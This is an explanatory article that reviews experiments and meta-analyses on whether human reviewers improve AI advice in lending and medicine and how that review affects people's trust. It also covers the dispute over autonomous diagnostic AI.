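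The researchers trained a neural network on more than a million past loans from an online lending platform. It predicted defaults with 73% accuracy from seven facts about each loan, such as the interest rate and the borrower's income. Twenty-seven of the bank's advisers then produced the reviewed advice. Each judged ten loans alone, then saw the AI's risk ratings and made final recommendations, and was paid €10 for a right answer on randomly chosen loans. Seeing the ratings raised the share of recommendations that matched the AI's from about 59% to 70%, so the advisers used the AI but did not simply copy it.

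The bankers' review did not improve the AI's advice. Their final recommendations were right 3 percentage points less often than the AI's, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only 27 bankers took part, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 points worse to 2 points better.

The researchers picked ten loans for the customers and used the bankers' most common answer on each as the reviewed advice. The AI's advice and the reviewed advice were each right on seven of the ten. The two differed on two loans, because the bankers had corrected one of the AI's mistakes and introduced one of their own.

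The analysis covered 130 customers. For each loan, they had €100 to invest or keep. They first decided without advice, then received advice and decided again. The researchers paid at least a tenth of them, chosen by lottery, the result of one decision, so the choices had real consequences, although the customers weren't risking their own savings. One group was told that its advice came from an AI, and another that it came from a banker who had worked with an AI. A third group got the same reviewed advice as the second but was told only about the banker.

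Customers' final decisions matched the human-reviewed advice 15.5 percentage points more often than the AI's advice, after adjustment for differences between customers and loans. The difference was 21.3 points for loans the advice rated as riskier. For safer loans it was 9.4 points, which was not statistically significant. Yang and colleagues suggest that people rely on a human more when they are uncertain. That is plausible, but chance could also explain the gap between the two figures.

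Customers who had heard only about the banker followed the advice about as often as those who knew an AI was involved. The banker's presence therefore seems to have persuaded them, rather than a belief that bankers and AI do better together.

The descriptions of the advice also differed. Customers who got reviewed advice read that the banker's commission rewarded recommendations in their interest, which alone might have reassured them. The researchers therefore ran an online experiment, with 87 people in the analysis, in which everyone got the same advice and learned that it was right about 70% of the time. People still followed it about 7 points more often when a banker was involved, even though on average they guessed that a banker would be right less than 70% of the time. But among people who were unsure of their own decisions, a banker's involvement increased emotional trust in the adviser,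 and those with more emotional trust followed the advice more.

### What the extra trust was worth

Yang and colleagues report that reviewed advice increased customers' payoffs by 44.92% compared with AI advice. This doesn't mean that they earned 45% more euros. The researchers compared logarithms of the payoffs, which give enormous weight to losing everything. Suppose the share of customers who lose their whole €100 falls from 20% to 12%, and everyone else keeps their €100. The average payoff rises from €80 to €88, or by 10%. On the researchers' scale, which adds one euro to each payoff before taking the logarithm, the average rises by 0.37:

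(0.88 − 0.80) × ln(101) = 0.37

Converting that back into a percentage gives a gain of about 45% (e^0.37 − 1).

The estimate also effectively rests on only four loans, because the advice sometimes differed between the groups and these were the loans where the recommendation and risk rating were identical. The advice happened to be right on all four, so following it more could only help. The gain came from the two riskier loans. The advice was to avoid both, and both defaulted.

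Across all ten loans and three groups, the average payoff fell from €115.20 before the advice to €110.80 after it. By the study's payoff formula, a customer who followed the AI on every loan would have averaged about €107, and one who followed the reviewed advice about €111. Both would have missed the most profitable loan, which would have turned €100 into €231. Ten loans are too few to judge the quality of the advice, and a cautious customer might accept a lower average to avoid defaults. The experiment is much better evidence that a banker's involvement changes what customers do than that it raises their payoffs.

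Following all advice more often helps only if the advice is right often enough. A reviewer who adds trust but no accuracy is therefore useful when the AI is good and people would otherwise ignore it. When the AI is worse than its users, the same reviewer increases the harm, a risk Yang and colleagues warn about. Customers can't tell which situation they are in, because the banker's involvement reassures them equally in both. A bank could help by publishing how often its reviewers change the AI's recommendations and how often those changes turn out to be right.

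Besides accuracy, another reason to want a human reviewer is that a banker can answer customers' questions and hear their complaints if something goes wrong. Some customers may want to pay for that, but they should know they aren't paying for better predictions.

### How a corrected mistake affects trust

Clients sometimes see an AI correct the expert they depend on. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with 157 people, who played students planning their courses with an adviser. In half of the conversations, the adviser failed to notice that the student had picked an invalid course. The adviser then found the mistake in a rule book, asked an AI to check the plan, or got an automatic warning from the AI. The final schedule was correct in every conversation.

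People trusted the adviser less after a mistake, even though the mistake had done no lasting harm. Without AI, their average trust was 85 out of 100 with no mistake and 64 with one. When the adviser asked the AI for help, the averages were 83 and 67. The researchers found no significant difference between the arrangements, although the drop was smaller with AI. People who saw the AI catch a mistake did not trust it significantly more than those who saw an error-free conversation. Trust in the adviser and the AI as a pair fell on two of three questions.

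Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) then tried a setting with higher stakes. They asked 166 people to watch a video and imagine they were having an ultrasound scan for a blood clot in the leg. The technician either made no mistakes or made two, such as losing sight of the vein, and corrected them using a reference book or an AI. The scan always succeeded in the end.

In the two studies combined, mistakes lowered trust in the expert from 79 to 68 out of 100 but had no significant effect on trust in the AI or the pair. The expert's loss of trust did not differ detectably between course planning and medicine. This doesn't prove the loss was equal, and the settings differed in more than their stakes, but the pattern is not limited to trivial decisions.

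How often the final result is wrong matters most to a client, although it is reasonable to think less of an expert who makes a mistake. Suppose an expert makes a mistake in 10% of cases and an AI catches nine out of ten of them, so that 1% of the results are wrong. The clients see nine corrected mistakes in every 100 cases. A colleague who makes as many mistakes without an AI may look more reliable, because nobody notices them at the time. Showing clients the corrections could therefore make them trust the safer expert less.

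The AI was always right in both studies, so they can't show whether clients would notice a bad correction. Participants also had little basis for judging the AI, because it gave no indication of how likely its advice was to be right.

In the ultrasound study, people rated the technician's expertise at 5.7 on a seven-point scale when the AI monitored the scan automatically, 5.0 when the technician asked it to check and 4.6 when the technician used only a reference book. The technician's performance was the same in all three arrangements, so the higher rating did not reflect greater skill. A patient could still reasonably prefer a clinic with automatic checks. In course planning, the arrangement made no significant difference to perceived expertise.

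Some participants thought a technician who asked the AI for help seemed inexperienced, while others thought it was conscientious. One suggested that the technician could receive the AI's alerts on a screen and present the check as routine. This might make the technician look more competent without improving the scan.

### Whether the doctor looks first

Patients also care about what the AI does for the doctor. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) asked people in Germany to imagine four visits to an eye doctor. The AI either only highlighted features in images of the retina or also suggested a diagnosis, which the doctor reviewed before deciding.

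In the first experiment, with 489 people, average trust in the doctor's decisions was 5.37 out of 7 when the AI only highlighted features and 5.00 when it suggested a diagnosis. People also felt somewhat more strongly that suggesting a diagnosis neglected what was unique about them. A second experiment, with 570 people, replicated these results and varied when the doctor looked at the AI's output. Suggesting a diagnosis reduced trust when the doctor saw the suggestion together with the images, but made no significant difference when the doctor examined the images first.

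In their comments, participants worried that a wrong AI suggestion would bias the doctor, and the mammography experiments show that this worry is justified. Having the doctor examine the images before seeing the advice only partly solves the problem, since wrong advice still misled dermatologists who had already made their own diagnosis. Patients who fully trust a doctor because the doctor looked first probably trust the procedure too much.

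Some patients use AI to check their doctor's assessment. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* reports that patients tended to trust their doctor more when they saw the AI's assessment as consistent with the doctor's, and often treated the agreement as independent confirmation. Disagreements were uncommon and rarely led patients to side with the AI. Most patients who saw a disagreement asked the doctor for clarification, reinterpreted the AI's answer or consulted another doctor.

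Agreement between a doctor and an AI is weaker evidence that they are right if the same symptoms mislead both, as they probably did in the Madrid consultations. If the two share many mistakes, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between two independent opinions.

### What people say and what they do

The bank experiment and its online follow-up paid people according to their choices, while the course-planning, ultrasound and eye-doctor studies asked people how they felt about imagined situations. This difference matters because trust can change without changing behaviour. In the first eye-doctor experiment, people's willingness to follow the doctor's advice did not differ significantly between when the AI highlighted features (5.62) and when it suggested a diagnosis (5.42). A small drop in stated trust may therefore have little effect on whether patients take their medicine,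 but people with a real illness might react more strongly than those who imagine one.

### Advice that only sounds like an expert's

A company can also make AI advice look more expert without having anyone review it. In *Trustworthy FinAInce*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) tested the writing style of financial advice separately from its attributed source. They had ChatGPT write advice on eight invented decisions, such as whether to pay off debt or buy travel insurance. They rewrote each answer by hand in two styles, that of a certified financial planner and that of an online forum, keeping the recommendation and main reasons the same. The 285 US adults who took part saw the advice with a correct source label, a wrong one or none.

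People rated the planner's style 0.33 standard deviations higher than the AI's on a combined scale of clarity, reasoning and relevance. They also worried less that the advice was misleading or could cause financial harm. When they compared all three styles side by side without labels, 48% ranked the planner's first and 21% the AI's. An expert label also made the source seem more knowledgeable, and the researchers found no sign that the label's effect depended on the style of the text.

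People worried more about harm when a decision had larger consequences. But Kapadia and colleagues found no robust evidence that higher stakes changed how much these worries, or people's other impressions of the advice, affected their trust.

These results concern stated opinions, and nobody in the experiment saw AI advice that a human had reviewed. But they show how easily a company could imitate the signs of review, since a language model can write like a financial planner when asked. Even a truthful claim of human involvement can be vague. According to Kapadia and colleagues, the finance company SoFi reports that its planners helped evaluate answers from its AI coach. Such testing may improve the system, but it doesn't mean that a planner has read the advice a particular customer receives.

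## Whether human-AI teams beat the better partner working alone

A human reviewer makes AI advice more accurate only if the two together make fewer mistakes than the AI alone. Researchers use the term "complementary performance" for cases where a human-AI team does better than either the human or the AI alone. Many people in medicine have taken it for granted. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) describes the idea that a person and a computer together outperform either one as the "fundamental theorem of informatics". Goh and colleagues' results contradict this idea, since physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on cases where GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

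### The dispute over autonomous AI in medicine

In August 2026 the medical journal *JAMA* published an essay by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. They argue that AI working alone may soon provide better care than doctors, whether or not the doctors use AI. Their claim covers gathering information from patients, diagnosis, choosing tests, recommending treatments and managing chronic diseases. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), they expect autonomous AI to be ready for "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030.

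The essay first argues that AI already does better than doctors at much of this work. OpenAI's o3 model put the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of those cases. In a randomized trial, diabetes patients who used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. The essay then argues that once AI is reliably better, a doctor who can overrule it will make care worse, because doctors tend to distrust algorithms and may lose skill as they come to rely on AI. It draws an analogy to chess, where computers alone had surpassed even the best human-computer teams by 2017.

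Two of the four have a financial interest in this conclusion. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an online clinic company that uses AI, and Vinod Khosla has investments in Curai Health and OpenAI. This is a reason to check how they chose their evidence, though it doesn't make them wrong. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) reports that they dismissed a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. The objection is reasonable, but it also applies to their main source on teams, a meta-analysis of experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023.

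The American Medical Association, which represents US doctors, takes the opposite view. Its August 2026 statement distinguishes AI as a supporting tool from the practice of medicine. *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) quotes its chief executive, John Whyte, as saying that physicians "have to be in the loop". Whyte asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room, but that question is about patients' preferences rather than error rates. TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina* reports his stronger objections, which concern the evidence, including that many of the studies were simulations and that some contradict the essay's thesis. Emanuel answers that the essay is a forecast about AI four years from now.

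The best argument for keeping doctors involved may be that they gather the facts an AI needs. Robert Wachter, chair of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, accepts that AI will often outperform doctors who have the same curated facts, and that doctors may get in its way. But patients usually don't know which facts matter. Wachter cites an Oxford study in which AI was much worse at diagnosis when lay people described a case to it than when it received the written case directly.

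Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply in Wachter (2026), *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, that the lay people in that study were describing somebody else's symptoms rather than their own, so a person who read about the worst headache of someone's life might tell the AI only about a "bad headache". This is a fair criticism of the study, but it doesn't show that real patients describe their symptoms well.

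### Beating the unaided human is a different test

Both sides can cite evidence that seems to support them, because studies compare teams with different baselines. The loan officer in the earlier example scored 78 with a credit model's help, which was better than the officer's unaided score of 70 but worse than the model's score of 80.

As Steyvers and Kumar point out in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, a person can beat their own unaided score by always following a more accurate AI. A higher score therefore doesn't show that the person contributed anything. Comparing the team with the unaided person is still the right test when the law requires a human to decide, since the hospital or bank then can't use the AI alone. Someone deciding whether to require a human at all needs to compare the team with the better partner working alone.

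Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, made both comparisons. They collected 370 results from 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To put accuracy, error rates and quality ratings on one scale, they used Hedges' *g*, which in essence is:

*g* = (team's average − comparison's average) / standard deviation

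The standard deviation measures how widely the scores are spread. These were the main results:

| Comparison | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against the unaided human | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better partner | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where the human was better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better than the human | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

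Suppose scores on a diagnostic test have a standard deviation of 10 points and the better partner averages 80. A *g* of −0.23 means the team averages 77.7, and a *g* of +0.64 means it averages 6.4 points more than unaided humans. So the typical team gained a good deal from the AI but would have scored slightly higher by leaving the decision to the better partner.

The average of −0.23 is a poor prediction for any particular team because the results varied greatly. It also depends on which experiments researchers ran, and might well have been positive if they had chosen more tasks where people were better than the AI. A hospital also has to know which partner is better before seeing the kind of scores that Vaccaro and colleagues had.

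### Why a stronger AI needs a more selective reviewer

Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same method for several tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the team 69%. When identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the team 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

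There is also an arithmetical reason. Suppose a doctor reviews an AI's answers to yes-or-no questions, and overrules 40% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. If the AI is right 70% of the time, the doctor raises accuracy to 75%:

0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 40% = 75%

If the AI is right 90% of the time, the same doctor lowers accuracy to 85%:

0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 40% = 85%

The doctor is no worse at spotting mistakes in the second case, but the AI makes fewer mistakes to correct and gives more right answers that the doctor might wrongly overrule. As an earlier example showed, when an AI is right 90% of the time, a reviewer must overrule its wrong answers at more than nine times the rate of its right ones to improve on the AI alone. The required ratio is 2.3 for an AI that is right 70% of the time and 49 for one that is right 98% of the time.

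This is the strongest support for the *JAMA* essay's forecast. If AI keeps improving and doctors' ability to spot its mistakes doesn't, reviewers who help today will eventually do harm. But each doctor's ratio can vary. A doctor who overrules an AI only when it has missed a known drug allergy could easily exceed 49. A reviewer who spoils a few harmless decisions but prevents a fatal one may also be worth having.

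Reviews of clinical studies have found a similar pattern. In *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (2025), Peng Liu, Jiaxin Zhang and colleagues analysed 52 studies and concluded that AI can improve clinicians' performance but that teams rarely achieve full complementarity, meaning they rarely outperform both the clinician and the AI working alone. Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones. Clinicians also gained more when they saw the case and the AI's output together than when they first decided alone. Both results would make sense if the AI was often the stronger partner, because following it more would then help.

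There is much less pooled evidence on language models. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Guoyong Wang, Kaijun Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only ten eligible studies and could pool accuracy results from just two. Doctors with a language model were right 1.59 times as often as those without one, but the confidence interval ran from 0.08 to 32.74, so the data are compatible with language models making doctors far less or far more accurate. In studies that also tested the model alone, the team did not always beat it.

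### Whether people could learn to be better partners

Most of these experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. The typical study had a single session, about 30 cases and no practice. Only ten of the 74 papers included any condition in which participants were told whether each answer was right.

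Berger and colleagues then compared results with and without this feedback. When people saw the AI's explanations but got no feedback, teams did worse than the better partner, with a *g* of −0.31. With both, the estimate was +0.30. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help only people who can find out how far to rely on them. This fits the income-guessing experiment by Behzad and colleagues, where feedback on unexplained suggestions hardly helped.

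Giving people feedback is promising, but the evidence for it is thin. The estimated effect of +0.30 rests on 24 results, and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48, so the true effect could be zero. None of the experiments randomly assigned people to get feedback or not, and those that gave feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. Even a strong effect in the laboratory might be hard to reproduce for doctors and lenders, who rarely get such prompt feedback.

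### Combining independent answers

A hospital could collect separate diagnoses from a doctor and an AI and combine them with a formula, instead of showing the doctor the AI's diagnosis. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, tested this on 2,133 written cases from an online platform where doctors practise diagnosis. They had 40,762 responses from physicians, each listing one or more possible diagnoses in order, and asked each of five language models for its five most likely diagnoses.

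Software first matched different names for the same disease. Each diagnosis then earned points according to its place on a list: one for first place, a half for second, a third for third, and so on. The researchers multiplied these points by a weight for the accuracy of the source, which they had estimated from other cases. Suppose an AI has a weight of 1 and two doctors have weights of 0.8:

| Diagnosis | AI | Doctor A | Doctor B | Total |
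|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary embolism | 0.5 (second) | 0.4 (second) | 0.4 (second) | 1.3 |
| Pneumonia | 1 (first) | – | – | 1.0 |
| Heart attack | – | 0.8 (first) | – | 0.8 |
| Broken rib | – | – | 0.8 (first) | 0.8 |

Pulmonary embolism comes first in the combined ranking although nobody ranked it first. The method works when wrong answers are spread across many diseases and right answers are concentrated on one.

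In the study, combining one physician's list of diagnoses with one language model's list gave better results on average than either alone, even though most of the models were more accurate than the average physician. The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34 to 54% of cases, depending on the model, and individual physicians had listed it in 30 to 38% of those cases. When a physician and a model were both wrong, they seldom made the same mistake. Two models were more likely than a model and a physician to agree on a wrong diagnosis, so a second model is not a full substitute for a physician.

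Adding a physician helped the best model least. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, so physicians may add less to newer, more accurate ones. A doctor who catches a third of the diagnoses an AI misses could add up to 13 percentage points if the AI misses 40%, but only about 3 if it misses 10%. The platform may also have left out many common, easy cases, so Zöller and colleagues regard the improvements as an upper limit on what to expect in practice.

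Yes-or-no questions are harder to improve in this way. If a doctor and an AI disagree and there is nothing else to go on, a formula can do no better than to side with whichever is usually right. A third opinion can break the tie. Suppose the AI is right 85% of the time, two doctors are each right 80% of the time, and all three make their mistakes independently. The AI and the first doctor are both right in 68% of cases and disagree in 29%. If the second doctor decides the disagreements, accuracy is 91.2%:

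68% + 0.29 × 80% = 91.2%

Only 29% of cases need a second doctor. Zöller and colleagues suggest testing a procedure like this. Some cases are hard for everyone, so real mistakes overlap and the gain would be smaller than if they were independent.

### When people have little to add

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) got a much less encouraging result with a newer model and lay people. They compared GPT-5-mini with online participants on questions that involved specialist knowledge, fact-checking, long documents and detecting deception. The AI was right 68.9% of the time, and a majority vote of participants was right 49.9% of the time. A rule that chose between the two answers according to their confidence was right 69.3% of the time, 0.4 percentage points more than the AI alone.

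Participants were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so a perfect rule for choosing between their answers would have scored about 78%. The confidence scores couldn't be used to identify those questions, because the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. Showing people the AI's two most likely answers on the questions where it was least confident raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. But they improved mainly by accepting correct suggestions, and their advantage over the AI was less than one question out of 122.

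A doctor working with an AI has better prospects than these lay people had, because the doctor has training and may have examined the patient. A loan officer who has interviewed an applicant is in a similar position. But even when the clinicians are good, teaming up may add little accuracy. In *Deep learning-based automated detection of fetal corpus callosum abnormalities in prenatal ultrasound*, an AI was about 97% accurate and senior clinicians were 96.8% accurate. Averaging the AI's probability with the seniors' confidence raised accuracy to 98.1%, but the test had only 100 cases.

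### What changes when one partner sees the other's answer

In the study by Zöller and colleagues, no doctor saw a model's list. Once a doctor sees the AI's answer, the two opinions are no longer independent, and some of the differences that make combining them useful disappear. Suppose that only the doctor would be right in 10 of 100 cases. If the doctor sees the AI's wrong answer first and adopts it in five of them, both opinions are wrong in those five cases, and no formula for combining them can recover the right answer.

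Clinicians can also mislead the AI. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports that when 21 language models received a clinician's wrong reasoning along with a difficult case, the share of cases in which they included the right diagnosis fell by an average of 5.4 percentage points. The drop was 10.4 points for GPT-5 without extended reasoning and between 1.7 and 4.4 points with it. A doctor who types in a suspected diagnosis and asks for a second opinion may therefore get their own opinion repeated back.

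Seeing the other partner's answer also has advantages, since a doctor can check the AI's reasons against the patient, which a formula can't do. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), individual physicians corrected 35% to 47% of their wrong diagnoses after seeing an AI's advice, though they also gave up some right ones.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 US physicians worked with a version of GPT-4 instructed to analyse each case separately from the physician, list where the two agreed and disagreed, and criticise each diagnosis. Physicians averaged 75% with ordinary reference sources, 82% when they gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, and 85% when they saw the AI's first. The AI alone scored 87%.

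The trial used the same cases as the one by Goh and colleagues, in which ordinary access to GPT-4 had hardly helped. The better result here suggests that doctors can benefit much more from an AI if the software makes them compare its reasoning with their own. The doctors working with the AI still did not beat the AI alone. The gap was not statistically significant, but the trial was too small to show that the two performed equally well.

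The separate analyses were also less independent than intended, probably because the physician's answers influenced the AI's when the physician went first. In a sample of these cases, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first.

### Newer systems and real patients

Recent studies have strengthened the claim that AI can diagnose better than doctors, but most did not test doctors working with AI. In October 2026 *Science* published Microsoft's test of a system that decides step by step what to ask and which tests to order. *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports that the system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on over 300 unusual cases, and that its tests cost less. An earlier comparison, which the *JAMA* essay cites, found a fourfold difference,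 but the physicians in it could not use textbooks or the internet, whereas those in the new study could. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) notes that the new study still used simulated consultations.

Another study in *Science* used records of real emergency patients in Boston. According to Hindustan Times' *Will AI diagnose your next disease?*, OpenAI's o1-preview used the notes made on arrival to find the exact or a very close diagnosis in 67% of 76 cases, compared with 55% and 50% for two senior doctors. This answers the complaint that AI does well only on tidy written cases. However, Adam Rodman, who worked on the study, told Narang (2026) that the result doesn't mean deploying such a model would improve patient care. Emergency doctors often have to decide who needs treatment first and who can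 go home, whatever the diagnosis.

In some studies that tested newer AI both alone and with doctors, the AI alone did much better than doctors using it. *RareLens* (2026) describes a system for rare diseases that handled 21.3% of cases successfully from start to finish. Physicians who used it succeeded in 10.0% of cases, and unaided physicians in 0.8%. The system made physicians about twelve times as successful, but they still succeeded less than half as often as it did alone. Rare diseases are an extreme case because most doctors have never seen them and have little basis for judging the AI's suggestions.

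The two comparisons with real patients had different results. Emanuel and Baker-Butler cite a study of 461 visits in which an AI questioned patients in an online chat and recommended treatment. Physicians then saw the patients and could look at the AI's recommendations, but their own were worse. This is better evidence for the essay's thesis than any written case. But the study compared recommendations, not patient outcomes, and the physicians may not have read the AI's advice.

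*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's AMIE system with 100 patients at a Boston clinic. Patients chatted with AMIE before their appointments, and their doctors received the transcript and AMIE's list of possible diagnoses. Evaluators then compared AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with the doctors', without knowing which were which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in how appropriate and safe the plans were, but they rated the doctors' plans as more practical and cost-effective.

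The doctors had AMIE's list, so this comes closer to comparing an AI with a team than with unaided doctors. The team did at least as well as AMIE on most measures and better on some. But 100 patients are too few to detect modest differences, and the clinic had excluded emergencies, pregnant patients and mental health problems. A doctor also watched every chat in case AMIE did something dangerous, but none had to stop one.

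Larger trials mostly address the easier test of whether doctors with AI support do better than doctors without it. *Evidence-Grounded AI for Musculoskeletal Care* (2026) describes a randomized study at Ruijin Hospital in China that made this comparison and enrolled 8,240 patients with bone, joint or muscle problems. Neither that study nor the Swedish mammography trial had a group in which the AI decided alone. Radiology is the one field where even the *JAMA* essay favours teams, because AI alone has not reliably beaten radiologists.

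### Work other than choosing an answer

About 85% of the results that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled came from tasks in which people chose among fixed options. Teams did worse than the better partner on these tasks (*g* = −0.27). On tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images, the estimate was +0.19. That gain was not statistically significant, but the difference between the two kinds of task was. One likely reason is that people and AI can do different parts of creative work, whereas in most decision tasks both answer the same question and the human chooses between their answers.

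*Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, a study of end-of-life decisions in intensive care, fits this idea. Thirty health professionals rated the medical validity of explanations written by physicians, explanations written by an AI, and AI drafts revised by a physician. An estimated 85.4% of the revised drafts' scores were 4 or higher, compared with 64.6% for the physicians' own texts and 53.3% for the AI's. The ratings came from one hospital and were based on invented scenarios, so they don't show how families would react.

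Wachter argues that doctors do many things besides diagnosing and choosing treatments, and compares them to doormen. Luxury buildings still employ doormen despite automatic doors, because doormen also accept parcels and listen to complaints. Likewise, patients may want a doctor to tell them bad news or help them decide what matters to them. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that, unlike keeping a doorman, keeping a less accurate doctor in charge might kill someone. Their reply is strongest against letting doctors overrule a better diagnosis, but it isn't a reason to stop doctors from explaining the diagnosis or discussing whether to treat it.
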